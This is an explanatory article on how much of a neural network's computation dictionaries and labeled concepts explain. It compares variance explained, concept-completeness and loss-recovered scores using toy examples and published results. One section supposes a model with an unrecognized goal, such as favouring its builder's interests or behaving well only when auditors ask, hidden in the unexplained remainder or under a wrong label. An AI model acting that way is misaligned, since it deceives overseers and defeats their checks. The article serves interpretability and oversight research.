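# How much of a neural network's computation a set of labeled concepts explains

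## Features, labels and the unexplained remainder

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on numbers set by a training process rather than on rules written by a person. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of these numbers. Its developers can look up every one and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain such answers. They commonly break the activity inside the network into pieces, describe each piece in ordinary words, and use those descriptions to explain the model's outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call the first two steps decomposition and description. They add a validation step and complain that the field has too often treated a plausible description as a finding.

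The pieces never account for everything, so researchers publish scores for how much a given set of pieces explains. Some scores are as high as 98% or even 99.96%. But the scores measure different things, and a description can score high and still leave out whatever decides the model's answers. This matters for safety, where one worry is that a model might have acquired a goal that nobody has recognized.

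### From activation to remainder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, which is usually a few thousand numbers long.

A single number in an activation vector rarely means anything on its own. Most researchers assume that the vector is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly some property of the text is present. A feature is one such direction, active on some inputs and inactive on others. Networks appear to represent more features than an activation has numbers, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this arrangement. The directions then have to overlap, so nobody can read the features directly from the individual numbers.

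So researchers train a second, smaller network to find them. Its product is a dictionary, a set of features whose weighted sum approximates the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the approximation, b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps nearly all the z's at zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that reconstructs its input activation. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Both approximations are imperfect, and the difference x − x̂ is the remainder. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call it "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*; other papers call it "error" or "residual".

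A feature is a direction and a strength, with no description attached, so someone has to work out what it stands for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a concept as an internal representation paired with a human-readable description. That description is the label, and it can be wrong even when the feature is real. Since dictionaries can hold millions of features, a language model usually writes the labels. In the basic method given by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the model compares texts on which the feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and names what the strong ones share.

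Suppose a tiny model answers yes-or-no questions in English and French, and its activation at the end of a question consists of three numbers. The first is 12 if the question is in French and 0 if it is in English. The second is 6 if the wording is formal and 0 if it is casual. The third is 2 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Suppose also that the eight possible kinds of question are equally common and that the model answers them all correctly.

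Suppose an SAE trained on these activations learns two features. One points along the first number and is labeled "French text", and the other points along the second and is labeled "formal tone". The third number varies so little that no feature covers it, so the constant b fills in its average, 1. For a formal French question whose answer is yes, the activation is (12, 6, 2), the dictionary's reconstruction is (12, 6, 1), and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). If the answer is no, the activation is (12, 6, 0), but the reconstruction is the same.

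To produce an answer, the model uses its activation to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. This model has four tokens, "oui", "non", "yes" and "no". Let x₁ and x₃ be the first and third numbers in the activation. Each logit is the sum of two terms. The first is x₁ for the French tokens and 12 − x₁ for the English ones. The second is 2x₃ for "oui" and "yes", and 4 − 2x₃ for "non" and "no". For the formal French question above, the logits are 16 for "oui", 12 for "non", 4 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which gives "oui" a probability of about 98%.

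The cross-entropy loss of such a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and 0.69 when it is 0.5, and the intact toy model averages 0.018. (Some papers instead use KL divergence, also in nats, which measures how far one whole predicted distribution is from another.) If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the model still picks the right language, but the third number is now always 1 and the model gives yes and no equal probability, which raises the loss to 0.69.

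### Four choices behind any percentage

The obvious way to measure how much of this model the dictionary explains is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the activation's variance. The three numbers contribute 36, 9 and 1 to the variance, 46 in all, and the squared error is 1, so the dictionary explains 45/46 of the variance, or 97.8%.

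Other calculations are just as legitimate. Several need a lower baseline, which usually comes from ablation, meaning that a component's contribution is removed by overwriting it with zeros, its average, or values from another input.

| Quantity | What counts as 0% | Inputs | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The average activation | All eight kinds | 97.8% |
| Loss | Activation set to zero | All eight kinds | 91.6% |
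| Loss | Activation set to its average | All eight kinds | 50.7% |
| Accuracy | Guessing among four tokens | All eight kinds | 33.3% |
| Variance | The average activation | Casual French questions | 0% |

Every row uses the same dictionary. The results differ partly because the rows measure different quantities. Explained variance weights each number by how much it varies, and the number that determines whether the answer is yes or no hardly varies. A different dictionary, with features for language and for the answer but none for tone, would explain only 80.4% of the variance without making the model's predictions any worse.

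Real models can be more lopsided than this toy example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers lies along a single direction, because of a few enormous values. Dictionaries reproduce that direction almost perfectly, which raises the overall score however poorly they reconstruct the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

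The gap between 91.6% and 50.7% comes from the baseline. Setting the toy activation to zero makes the model predict "no" in English with great confidence, which gives an average loss of 8 nats. Guessing uniformly among the four tokens would give 1.39. Almost any dictionary scores well against that baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) criticize their own result for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their SAE with 16 million features, inserted into OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but the altered model's loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

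The same problem arises with circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers propose as responsible for a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the share of the model's behavior that one much-studied circuit reproduced depended on how the experimenters ablated the rest of the model. In one version, the median was well over 100%, which makes the figure hard to interpret as a share of the model's behavior.

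The score also depends on the inputs. Among casual French questions, language and tone never change, so the only variance left is in the part that the dictionary lacks, and its score falls to zero. With real models, an average can depend on whether the first token of each text is counted. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out cut the dominant direction's share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, though in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. The choice of inputs also affects which features an SAE learns in training. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data have them. That absence would barely change a score averaged over general text.

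The last choice is whether to attribute the explained variance to the features or to their labels. Every figure in the table attributes it to the features. The labeled share is the part of the variance carried by features that have a label. Without a label on the tone feature, this share would be 36/46, or 78.3%. Even a wrong label would bring it back up to 97.8%.

Researchers have mislabeled features. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how a language model adds two-digit numbers. One feature was active when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but the researchers had concluded from example texts that it marked sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake by running all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing where the feature was active. Hardly any other subject allows such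 an exhaustive check, and the researchers wonder how much worse their labels must be for something like gradations of refusal.

### Two places a goal could go unnoticed

An unrecognized goal is an aim that shapes a model's behavior but that no label in the concept set describes. There are two places it could be.

A small unexplained remainder could contain an important part of the computation. Suppose the toy model's third number tracks the answer that suits the company that built the model, rather than the correct answer, and the two happen to coincide on the eight test questions. This number makes up 2.2% of the variance, but it alone determines whether the model answers yes or no. Someone who read only the labels "French text" and "formal tone" would have no hint of it.

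The goal could also lie in the explained part, under a wrong label. For example, if formal questions come mostly from auditors, people might label a feature "formal tone" when it tracks whether an auditor is asking. Later layers could then use that feature to make the model behave well only during audits. Even a dictionary with no remainder would not help, because the feature is already in it but mislabeled.

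There is evidence that labeled concepts miss computation both in the remainder that features leave unexplained and in the gap between a feature and its label. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the remainder, on average, from the activation with a linear map, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a sign that dictionaries miss structured parts of what a model represents, and not just noise. The remainder can also be larger in the places an investigator wants to examine. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal of a scrambled request for malware, nearly everything on the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace the refusal back to its origin. They list the gap between a feature and its human interpretation as a separate major source of error, and say that their labels are typically much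 too coarse.

The two problems need different remedies, and progress on one may set back the other. A bigger dictionary usually leaves a smaller remainder, but its features are narrower, and Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad labels then become a more serious problem. Their example is a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high on an automated test because the score depended mainly on covering the cases where the feature is active, and hardly dropped when the label also covered many others. A researcher who enlarges a dictionary and reports only the smaller remainder would miss this loss of label accuracy.

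It is harder to say how small the remainder must be before it cannot contain a goal. That depends on how much computation a goal needs, and in the toy model one number was enough.

### What "completeness" names

Several of the scores are called "completeness" but measure different things. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for the accuracy recoverable from concept scores alone. Ameisen and colleagues use it for influence within an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation behind one answer, in which "error nodes" represent the unexplained remainder. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to circuits. If a model has two backup routes to the same answer, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the output but is incomplete.

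Distinct names keep these apart.

| Name | What it measures | What counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | How closely the dictionary rebuilds activations | Always predicting the average |
| Concept-completeness score | Accuracy recoverable from concept scores alone | Chance |
| Loss recovered | How much of the loss caused by ablation the reconstruction wins back | The ablated model |
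| Graph completeness score and replacement score | Influence in an attribution graph that comes from features | All influence from error nodes |
| Circuit completeness | Whether a subnetwork contains every component used for a task | No fixed zero |
| Concept contribution | Share of absolute logit magnitude that passes through a built-in concept layer | Everything bypasses the layer |

Some of these quantities constrain one another. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare three errors. Reconstruction error is the typical size of the remainder. Fidelity error is how far the model's output moves when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Model completeness error is the output error left over when the best possible predictor works from the concepts alone. They prove that

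model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most that the output can move per unit of change in the activation. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees a perfect output. A merely good one guarantees little when L is large. In the toy model L is 4, so a remainder of length 1 can move the four logits by a combined distance of 4, and that is exactly how far it moves them.

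## Predicting the output from concept scores alone

The model completeness error on the left side of that inequality is a recent version of a score that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019 for image and text classifiers. Earlier methods could show that a concept affected a prediction, for example that stripes raised a classifier's score for "zebra", but a researcher could find ten such concepts and still miss the most important one. Yeh and colleagues tested whether a set of concepts was sufficient by discarding everything in the activation except the concept scores and measuring how often the classifier could still get the right answer.

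### Computing the score

1. Split the network at one layer. The first part, φ, turns an input x into an activation. The second part, h, turns the activation into a prediction.
2. Represent each concept as a direction of length 1 in activation space. The concept's score on an input is the inner product of that direction with the activation, which is large when the two point the same way.
3. Set every score below a threshold to zero. A low score only means that the input is not close to the concept, so differences among low scores carry no meaning.
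4. Train a small network g, the decoder, to turn the concept scores back into a full activation.
5. Run h, unchanged, on the decoder's output and count how often the prediction matches the correct label.
6. Rescale that accuracy so that chance is 0 and the full model is 1.

As a formula:

concept-completeness score = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the accuracy from step 5 with the best possible decoder. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 0.10. If the full model is right 90% of the time and the decoder is right 82% of the time from the concept scores alone, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. The toy model's 33.3% for accuracy comes from the same formula, with 0.50 for the concepts, 0.25 for chance and 1.00 for the model.

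Nobody can search through every possible decoder, so Yeh's group trained one with two layers and 500 hidden units. They also divided each input into parts, such as patches of an image or runs of ten words, and scored each part separately on every concept. With four concepts, a review with 40 runs of words would therefore give the decoder 160 numbers.

Their best-known figure comes from a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts scored 0.97, which means that predictions from the concept scores alone were about 89% accurate, if chance is 50%. An algorithm found these concepts by training the four directions together with the decoder to make the predictions correct, with extra terms that favored directions that differed from one another and whose closest examples resembled them. The high score is thus partly a result of optimizing for it.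 People could name the concepts only afterwards, by reading the runs of words closest to each direction. For one concept these were full of "worst" and "awful", and for another "excellent" and "perfect".

A second experiment on the same classifier tested the concepts more directly. The researchers added five of a concept's closest word sequences to the end of every test review. The classifier's average output, where higher means more positive, fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the "worst" concept and rose to 0.678 for the "excellent" one. So the directions track something that affects the classifier. But a phrase like "wasting my time" would sway almost any classifier of film reviews, and the experiment does not show that the classifier uses only these four concepts.

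### One missing concept can cost everything

A set can include almost every concept a model uses and still score 0, so a score of 0.90 does not mean 90% of the concepts or 90% of the reasoning. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model receives m independent coin flips, coded as 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd. This function is called XOR. Each flip is a concept, and the full set predicts the output perfectly, so it scores 1. If one flip is left out, the total is equally likely to be odd or even given the others. Accuracy therefore drops to 50%, which is chance, and the score drops to 0, even when the set contains 99 of the model's 100 concepts.

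Sensitivity methods do badly on the same example. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the best-known of these methods, checks whether a small step in a concept's direction raises the output for a class. Under XOR, changing a flip from 0 to 1 raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half, so TCAV may miss the concept.

Since concepts can depend on each other like this, dividing the credit among them takes some care. The same paper introduces ConceptSHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Add the concepts one at a time, in some order, and note how much each raises the completeness score when it joins. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is its average rise over all possible orders:

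s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

Here η is the concept-completeness score and S runs over the sets of concepts that leave out concept i. The values always add up to the score of the full set. (For the film reviews, the four printed values are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901 and not to the reported 0.97.)

A concept's ConceptSHAP value does not show what would happen if the concept were removed. If the output is the XOR of two coin flips, the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the second flip is added. Each flip comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 0.5, and removing either one drops the score back to 0. Two identical concepts that each predict the output perfectly also get 0.5 each, because whichever is added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing, but removing one of them leaves the score at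 1.

### Correct labels and the model's own answers

Both accuracies in the formula are measured against the dataset's correct labels. But someone who wants to explain a model usually wants to predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

In the example with ten classes, the full model is right on 90 of 100 inputs and the concept version is right on 82. The two agree on 92 inputs if the concept version repeats all 10 of the model's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, and makes 8 more of its own, but they agree on only 72 if they never err on the same input. The score is 0.90 in both cases. If one concept marked exactly the inputs the model gets wrong, a decoder that used it to reproduce those mistakes would score lower than one that used it to correct them. This is the wrong incentive for anyone looking for an unrecognized goal, which may well appear in wrong answers.

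Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the correct labels with the model's own outputs. Their example is a model that decides on loans. Whether the borrower later repaid has no bearing on how much the applicant's profession influenced the model. With this change the full model's accuracy is 1 by definition, and for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the best decoder no longer requires any training. It takes a majority vote: among the inputs that have the concept, it gives the model's most common answer, and it does the same among the inputs that lack it. If the concept c(x) and the prediction h(x) are each +1 or −1, the accuracy before rescaling is

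½ + ½ × Σ |average of h(x) when c(x) = ℓ| × P(c(x) = ℓ),

where the sum runs over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1.

Suppose 40 of 100 photos contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 36 of them. It also answers "zebra" for 6 of the 60 photos without stripes. The average of h is (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8 with stripes and (6 − 54)/60 = −0.8 without, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.90. Counting gives the same result, since the majority vote in each group matches the model's answer on 36 + 54 = 90 of the 100 photos.

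The closed form shows that the only data the score uses is how often the concept and the answer occur together. If grassland appeared in exactly the same 40 photos, "grassland" would also score 0.90, even if the model ignored the background. The score also depends on what counts as chance. If the model answers "not a zebra" for 95 photos out of 100, the majority vote is right 95% of the time even with a concept unrelated to zebras. Measured against a coin flip, that concept scores 0.90 after rescaling. In general, rare behaviors barely change an average of this kind.

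Some later papers depart from the original formula. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points, such as molecules, or the points within them. They clustered the activations and treated each cluster as a concept. They then trained a separate classifier (they recommend a decision tree) to predict the correct label from the cluster, and reported its accuracy as the completeness score.

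| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Reported completeness score | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

On four of the seven datasets, the score is higher than the accuracy of the model it is supposed to explain. This is possible because the decision tree learns from the correct labels and does not use the model's later layers, so it can do better than those layers on the same activations. It can also get the right answer in a way unrelated to how the model got its answer.

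These figures also lack the rescaling in step 6, so they are not comparable with the 0.97 for film reviews. Mutagenicity has two classes. With chance at 0.5, its 0.713 becomes (0.713 − 0.5) / (0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58, and Reddit-Binary's 0.967 becomes 1.17. The paper's reading of 0.713, that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, is too generous when guessing would already get half of it right. (The seven scores average 0.891, although the abstract gives 0.753.)

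*CEBaB* (2022) stays closer to the original. It uses the rescaled formula, the model's own later layers and a decoder of the same size, on reviews with four concepts: ambiance, food, service and noise. The score was above 0.9 for every model tested. People named the concepts in advance, so nobody had to guess afterwards what a direction stood for. But a direction that separates good service from bad may also reflect whether the reviewer was happy overall, and the decoder can use that information.

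### What the best possible decoder can do

The most serious problem with using the best possible decoder is that it can do computation the model doesn't do. Suppose a model does arithmetic homework by copying from an answer key that comes with the problems, and a researcher's concepts describe the digits in each problem but not the key. The digits are present in the activation, so the concept scores contain them. A strong enough decoder can learn to do the sums itself and produce an activation that makes h print the result. The concepts then get a perfect score, although the model never used them to find an answer. Scoring against the model's own outputs does not help, because the key is correct, so copying and calculating give the same outputs.

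Taken literally, the formula can give a high score even to a single meaningless concept. Concept scores are usually real numbers, so a single random direction tends to give every input a different score, at least without the threshold. The decoder could then be a lookup table that maps each input's score to an activation from which h produces the correct label. As long as h can produce every label, accuracy is 100%. For the classifier with ten classes, the formula would give one meaningless concept a score of (1.00 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1.125. The XOR example avoids this problem only because each concept there is 0 or 1, so the remaining flips contain no information about the missing one.

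In practice, researchers train a decoder of limited size and test it on new inputs, where a lookup table is useless. A published score therefore differs from the quantity in the definition, because it depends on the decoder and its training data as well as on the concepts.

Research on causal abstraction, a different method that tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, shows how much a powerful map can do. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and uses an alignment map to convert the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher copies those coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm's output would if its variable had been swapped.

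Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under some fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. (The others are that the inputs can be listed one by one and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.)

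The experiments went further than the theorem, because the match also appeared in networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a text in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched untrained language models from the Pythia family, whose weights were still random, 100% of the time. A random network still passes along enough information to identify its input, and the map can do the remaining computation.

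The theorem is about alignment maps, which take the entire activation as input, while a decoder takes only the concept scores. But both fail in the same way. Either one can identify which input it has been given and then produce an activation that leads to the desired output, so the researcher credits the network with computation that the map or decoder did. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) raises a similar objection to another completeness score, for models that pass some information around their concepts. If a single unlabeled neuron carries that information and the concepts determine its value, the score is 1, even though nobody can interpret the neuron.

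### Restricting the decoder

The natural fix is to give the decoder less freedom. Yeh and colleagues already do this by keeping the model's own later layers, so that the score reflects the network they want to explain. This also saves computing time. *GCExplainer* lacks this safeguard, as does the model completeness error of Kůr and colleagues, which allows any predictor. Their fidelity error is stricter because it uses the dictionary's own decoder, which was usually trained to reconstruct activations rather than to perform the task. If a set of concepts has a tiny model completeness error but a large fidelity error, the concept scores contain the information needed to predict the model's output, but the dictionary does not decode it into a form the model can use.

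Another option is to allow only linear maps, and results from Sutter and colleagues give this some support. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, while linear maps improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Making the test inputs less like the training inputs also helps. When the names in the two sets did not overlap, even the flexible map did badly.

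However, a restricted decoder can give a low score to a concept that the model uses. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle in its activation space, and a researcher describes them with a single concept that runs from 0 for Monday to 1 for Sunday. The concept is right, but a linear decoder can only turn one number into points on a straight line, so most of the days end up in the wrong place. There is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. A low score may therefore mean that the concepts are missing something or that the decoder is too weak, and Sutter's group know of no principled way to decide how much to restrict the decoder. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the features are linear.

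Even with a linear decoder, meaningless concepts can score well. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that image classifiers that predict from concept scores can reach competitive accuracy with random directions, which mean nothing. They explain that activations with thousands of numbers often vary in far fewer independent ways. If the activations fill a flat subspace with 50 dimensions, 50 random directions give 50 equations in 50 unknowns, so the decoder can recover the whole activation with a single matrix. The model's own final layer then gives exactly its original answer. (A similar problem in models with a built-in concept layer is called leakage.) Using fewer concepts prevents this, even though keeping the later layers and restricting the decoder to linear maps does not. The threshold in step 3 also partly prevents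 it, because it destroys some of the information, but a later review by three of the score's inventors, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), leaves the threshold out.

Linear maps can also mislead when they involve only two dimensions. In *Parasite Features*, a follow-up on causal abstraction, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. They looked for where the model represents the carry, which is needed when the ones digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, erasing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They rotated the activation, applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and found a place where the intervention worked well.

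One direction in that plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another pushed the answer up or down by 10. The map had joined two directions that the model does not connect. When the researchers ablated the whole plane, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not do its carrying in that plane, but not quite proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The concept-completeness score includes no such test. It measures how well an answer can be recovered from the concepts, so a researcher has to remove them from the model separately to find out whether its answers depend on them.

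Yeh and colleagues write that if a set of concepts has a very high completeness score but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard for people to grasp. This possibility is close to the worry about unrecognized goals. But a set of random directions can also score high and make no sense, and in that case the incoherence comes from the researcher's choice of directions, not the network's reasoning. One way to tell the difference is to score the same number of random directions with the same kind of decoder. If they do about as well, the high score is not evidence that the network relies on the labeled concepts or on ones that are hard for people to grasp. TCAV already compares its concepts with random ones, but the completeness formula compares concepts only with guessing.

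## Loss recovered when a dictionary replaces a layer

A dictionary comes with its own decoder, so researchers can test it without training a new one. They put the dictionary's reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The result, loss recovered, is a common score for SAEs.

### Splicing in the reconstruction

1. Run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, which gives an activation x at each token position.
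2. Replace each x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂.
3. Run the remaining layers as usual and compute the cross-entropy loss, averaged over many texts.
4. Do the same with the intact model and with an ablated model, whose activation at that layer is usually all zeros.

The score is the share of the damage from ablation that the reconstruction avoids:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

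Suppose the intact model's loss is 2.0 nats. Replacing the layer's output with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, and replacing it with the dictionary's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.1. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.1) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 99%. The 0.1-nat gap between the intact model and the one using the reconstruction means the latter typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability.

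The percentage depends on the baseline, even when the gap stays the same. If replacing the activations with their average instead of zeros gives a loss of 4.0, the same reconstruction recovers 1.9 / 2.0, or 95%. Now suppose the SAE reconstructs only the output of one sublayer, and the model has a loss of 2.5 without that sublayer. A gap of 0.1 nats then gives a score of 80%. Percentages for different parts of a model are therefore comparable only if ablating those parts raises the loss by similar amounts.

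Zeros are a lenient baseline here, as in the toy model. A dictionary with no features, which always outputs the average activation, would recover (12.0 − 4.0) / 10.0 = 80% of the loss.

The gap can also be small even when individual predictions have changed. If splicing raises the probability of the correct token from 0.4 to 0.8 in one text and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 in another, the average loss stays the same. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions would be positive in both texts, which is a reason to report it as well.

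### The same gap as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues instead expressed the gap in terms of pretraining compute. Within a family of language models, loss falls predictably as developers use more compute for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. One can therefore estimate how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. By this measure, GPT-4 with their SAE inserted was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

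The SAE's score of 98.2% against zero ablation can also be right, because the two figures compare the same gap with different things. Zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that 1.8% of that damage can still be a lot. If zeroing raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, as in the example above, the gap would be 0.18 nats. Most of the fall in loss comes early in training, when a model learns which words are common and how sentences are put together, and later improvements are small and take much more compute. If the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.18 nats, replacing the activation with the SAE's output would undo that whole improvement.

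The 10% figure is more informative for judging whether a dictionary captures what makes a strong model strong, but it has drawbacks. It requires a curve of loss against compute for the model's family, which outsiders often lack. The same gap in loss also looks worse for a model on a flatter part of the curve. Equal loss doesn't imply equal abilities, so GPT-4 with a dictionary spliced in may fail at different things than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

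The figure dates from 2024 and covers a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, on texts of 64 tokens. Replacing all of a model's MLP sublayers (the parts of each layer that process every token position separately) is a harder test, because the replacements' errors can compound.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Loss recovered, measured against ablation, is now often so close to 100% that it barely distinguishes one dictionary from another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data raised the score of one kind of SAE only from 0.995 to 0.997. These SAEs had about 1,700 to 1,900 features active at a time, compared with 50 or 100 for the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for Alibaba's Qwen models. An activation has only a few thousand numbers, and Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the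 count of active features approaches that size. A score of 0.997 is therefore much less impressive with 1,900 active features than it would be with 50.

Two large releases report the raw increase in loss instead of a percentage. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) published dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They say researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and that it is still an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

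They also trained a few of their SAEs further to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. This may well make a dictionary more useful, but it has a milder form of the problem with trained decoders, because the dictionary can now learn whatever lowers the loss, including computation that the model does elsewhere.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on smaller Qwen3 models. Doubling the target number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the models' predictions.

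The two teams got different results on which part of a layer is hardest to replace. In Gemma 3, reconstructing the main activation passed from layer to layer raised the loss more than reconstructing the output of an attention sublayer, the part that moves information between token positions. In Qwen3, reconstructing attention outputs tended to raise the loss more. This may be partly because Google's researchers recorded attention before its final linear step, while He's group recorded it after.

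Some of the damage comes from how SAEs allocate their limited number of active features. In models where one direction holds nearly all the variance, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active features used about 63 of them for that direction on tokens with extreme values. When they removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the new SAEs damaged the model up to 44% less. But because the direction now bypasses the dictionary, it still counts as explained in the loss recovered score even though no feature describes it.

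### What the remainder consists of

If the remainder were random noise, nobody would need to interpret it. Engels and colleagues tested this by splitting it in two. They looked for the linear map that best predicts the remainder from the original activation:

remainder = Bx + (remainder − Bx)

They fitted the matrix B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. A constant term is omitted here. They call the first part linear error and the second part nonlinear error.

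A missing feature can produce purely linear error. In the toy model, the remainder is (0, 0, x₃ − 1), so B copies the third number and the constant subtracts 1. An SAE produces nonlinear error if, for example, it has the right feature but switches it off whenever its strength is below 3. The remainder then equals the strength below 3 and is 0 otherwise, and no linear map can reproduce that sudden drop.

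The linear part is the half of the remainder, on average, that a linear formula could predict from the activation. Such a formula predicts the remainder's norm, or length, even better. The paper's abstract puts this at more than 90%, and for individual SAEs the formula predicted 70% to 95% of the squared length. The activation can therefore be used to predict quite accurately where the SAE will do badly, even when it can't be used to predict what the SAE will miss. Larger SAEs also do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

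B does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. Reconstructions from Google's earlier Gemma Scope SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if B only corrected for that, the linear error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine between them was around 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Adding Bx to the reconstruction would raise the variance score by predicting the linear part, but it wouldn't explain that part or help anyone understand the model. B has no labels, and for Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, it has almost 13 million entries.

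Bigger dictionaries seem able to learn the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, SAEs with more features left less linear error, but about the same nonlinear error when the number of active features was held fixed. If this trend continues, enlarging the dictionary alone won't reduce the total error below the nonlinear part.

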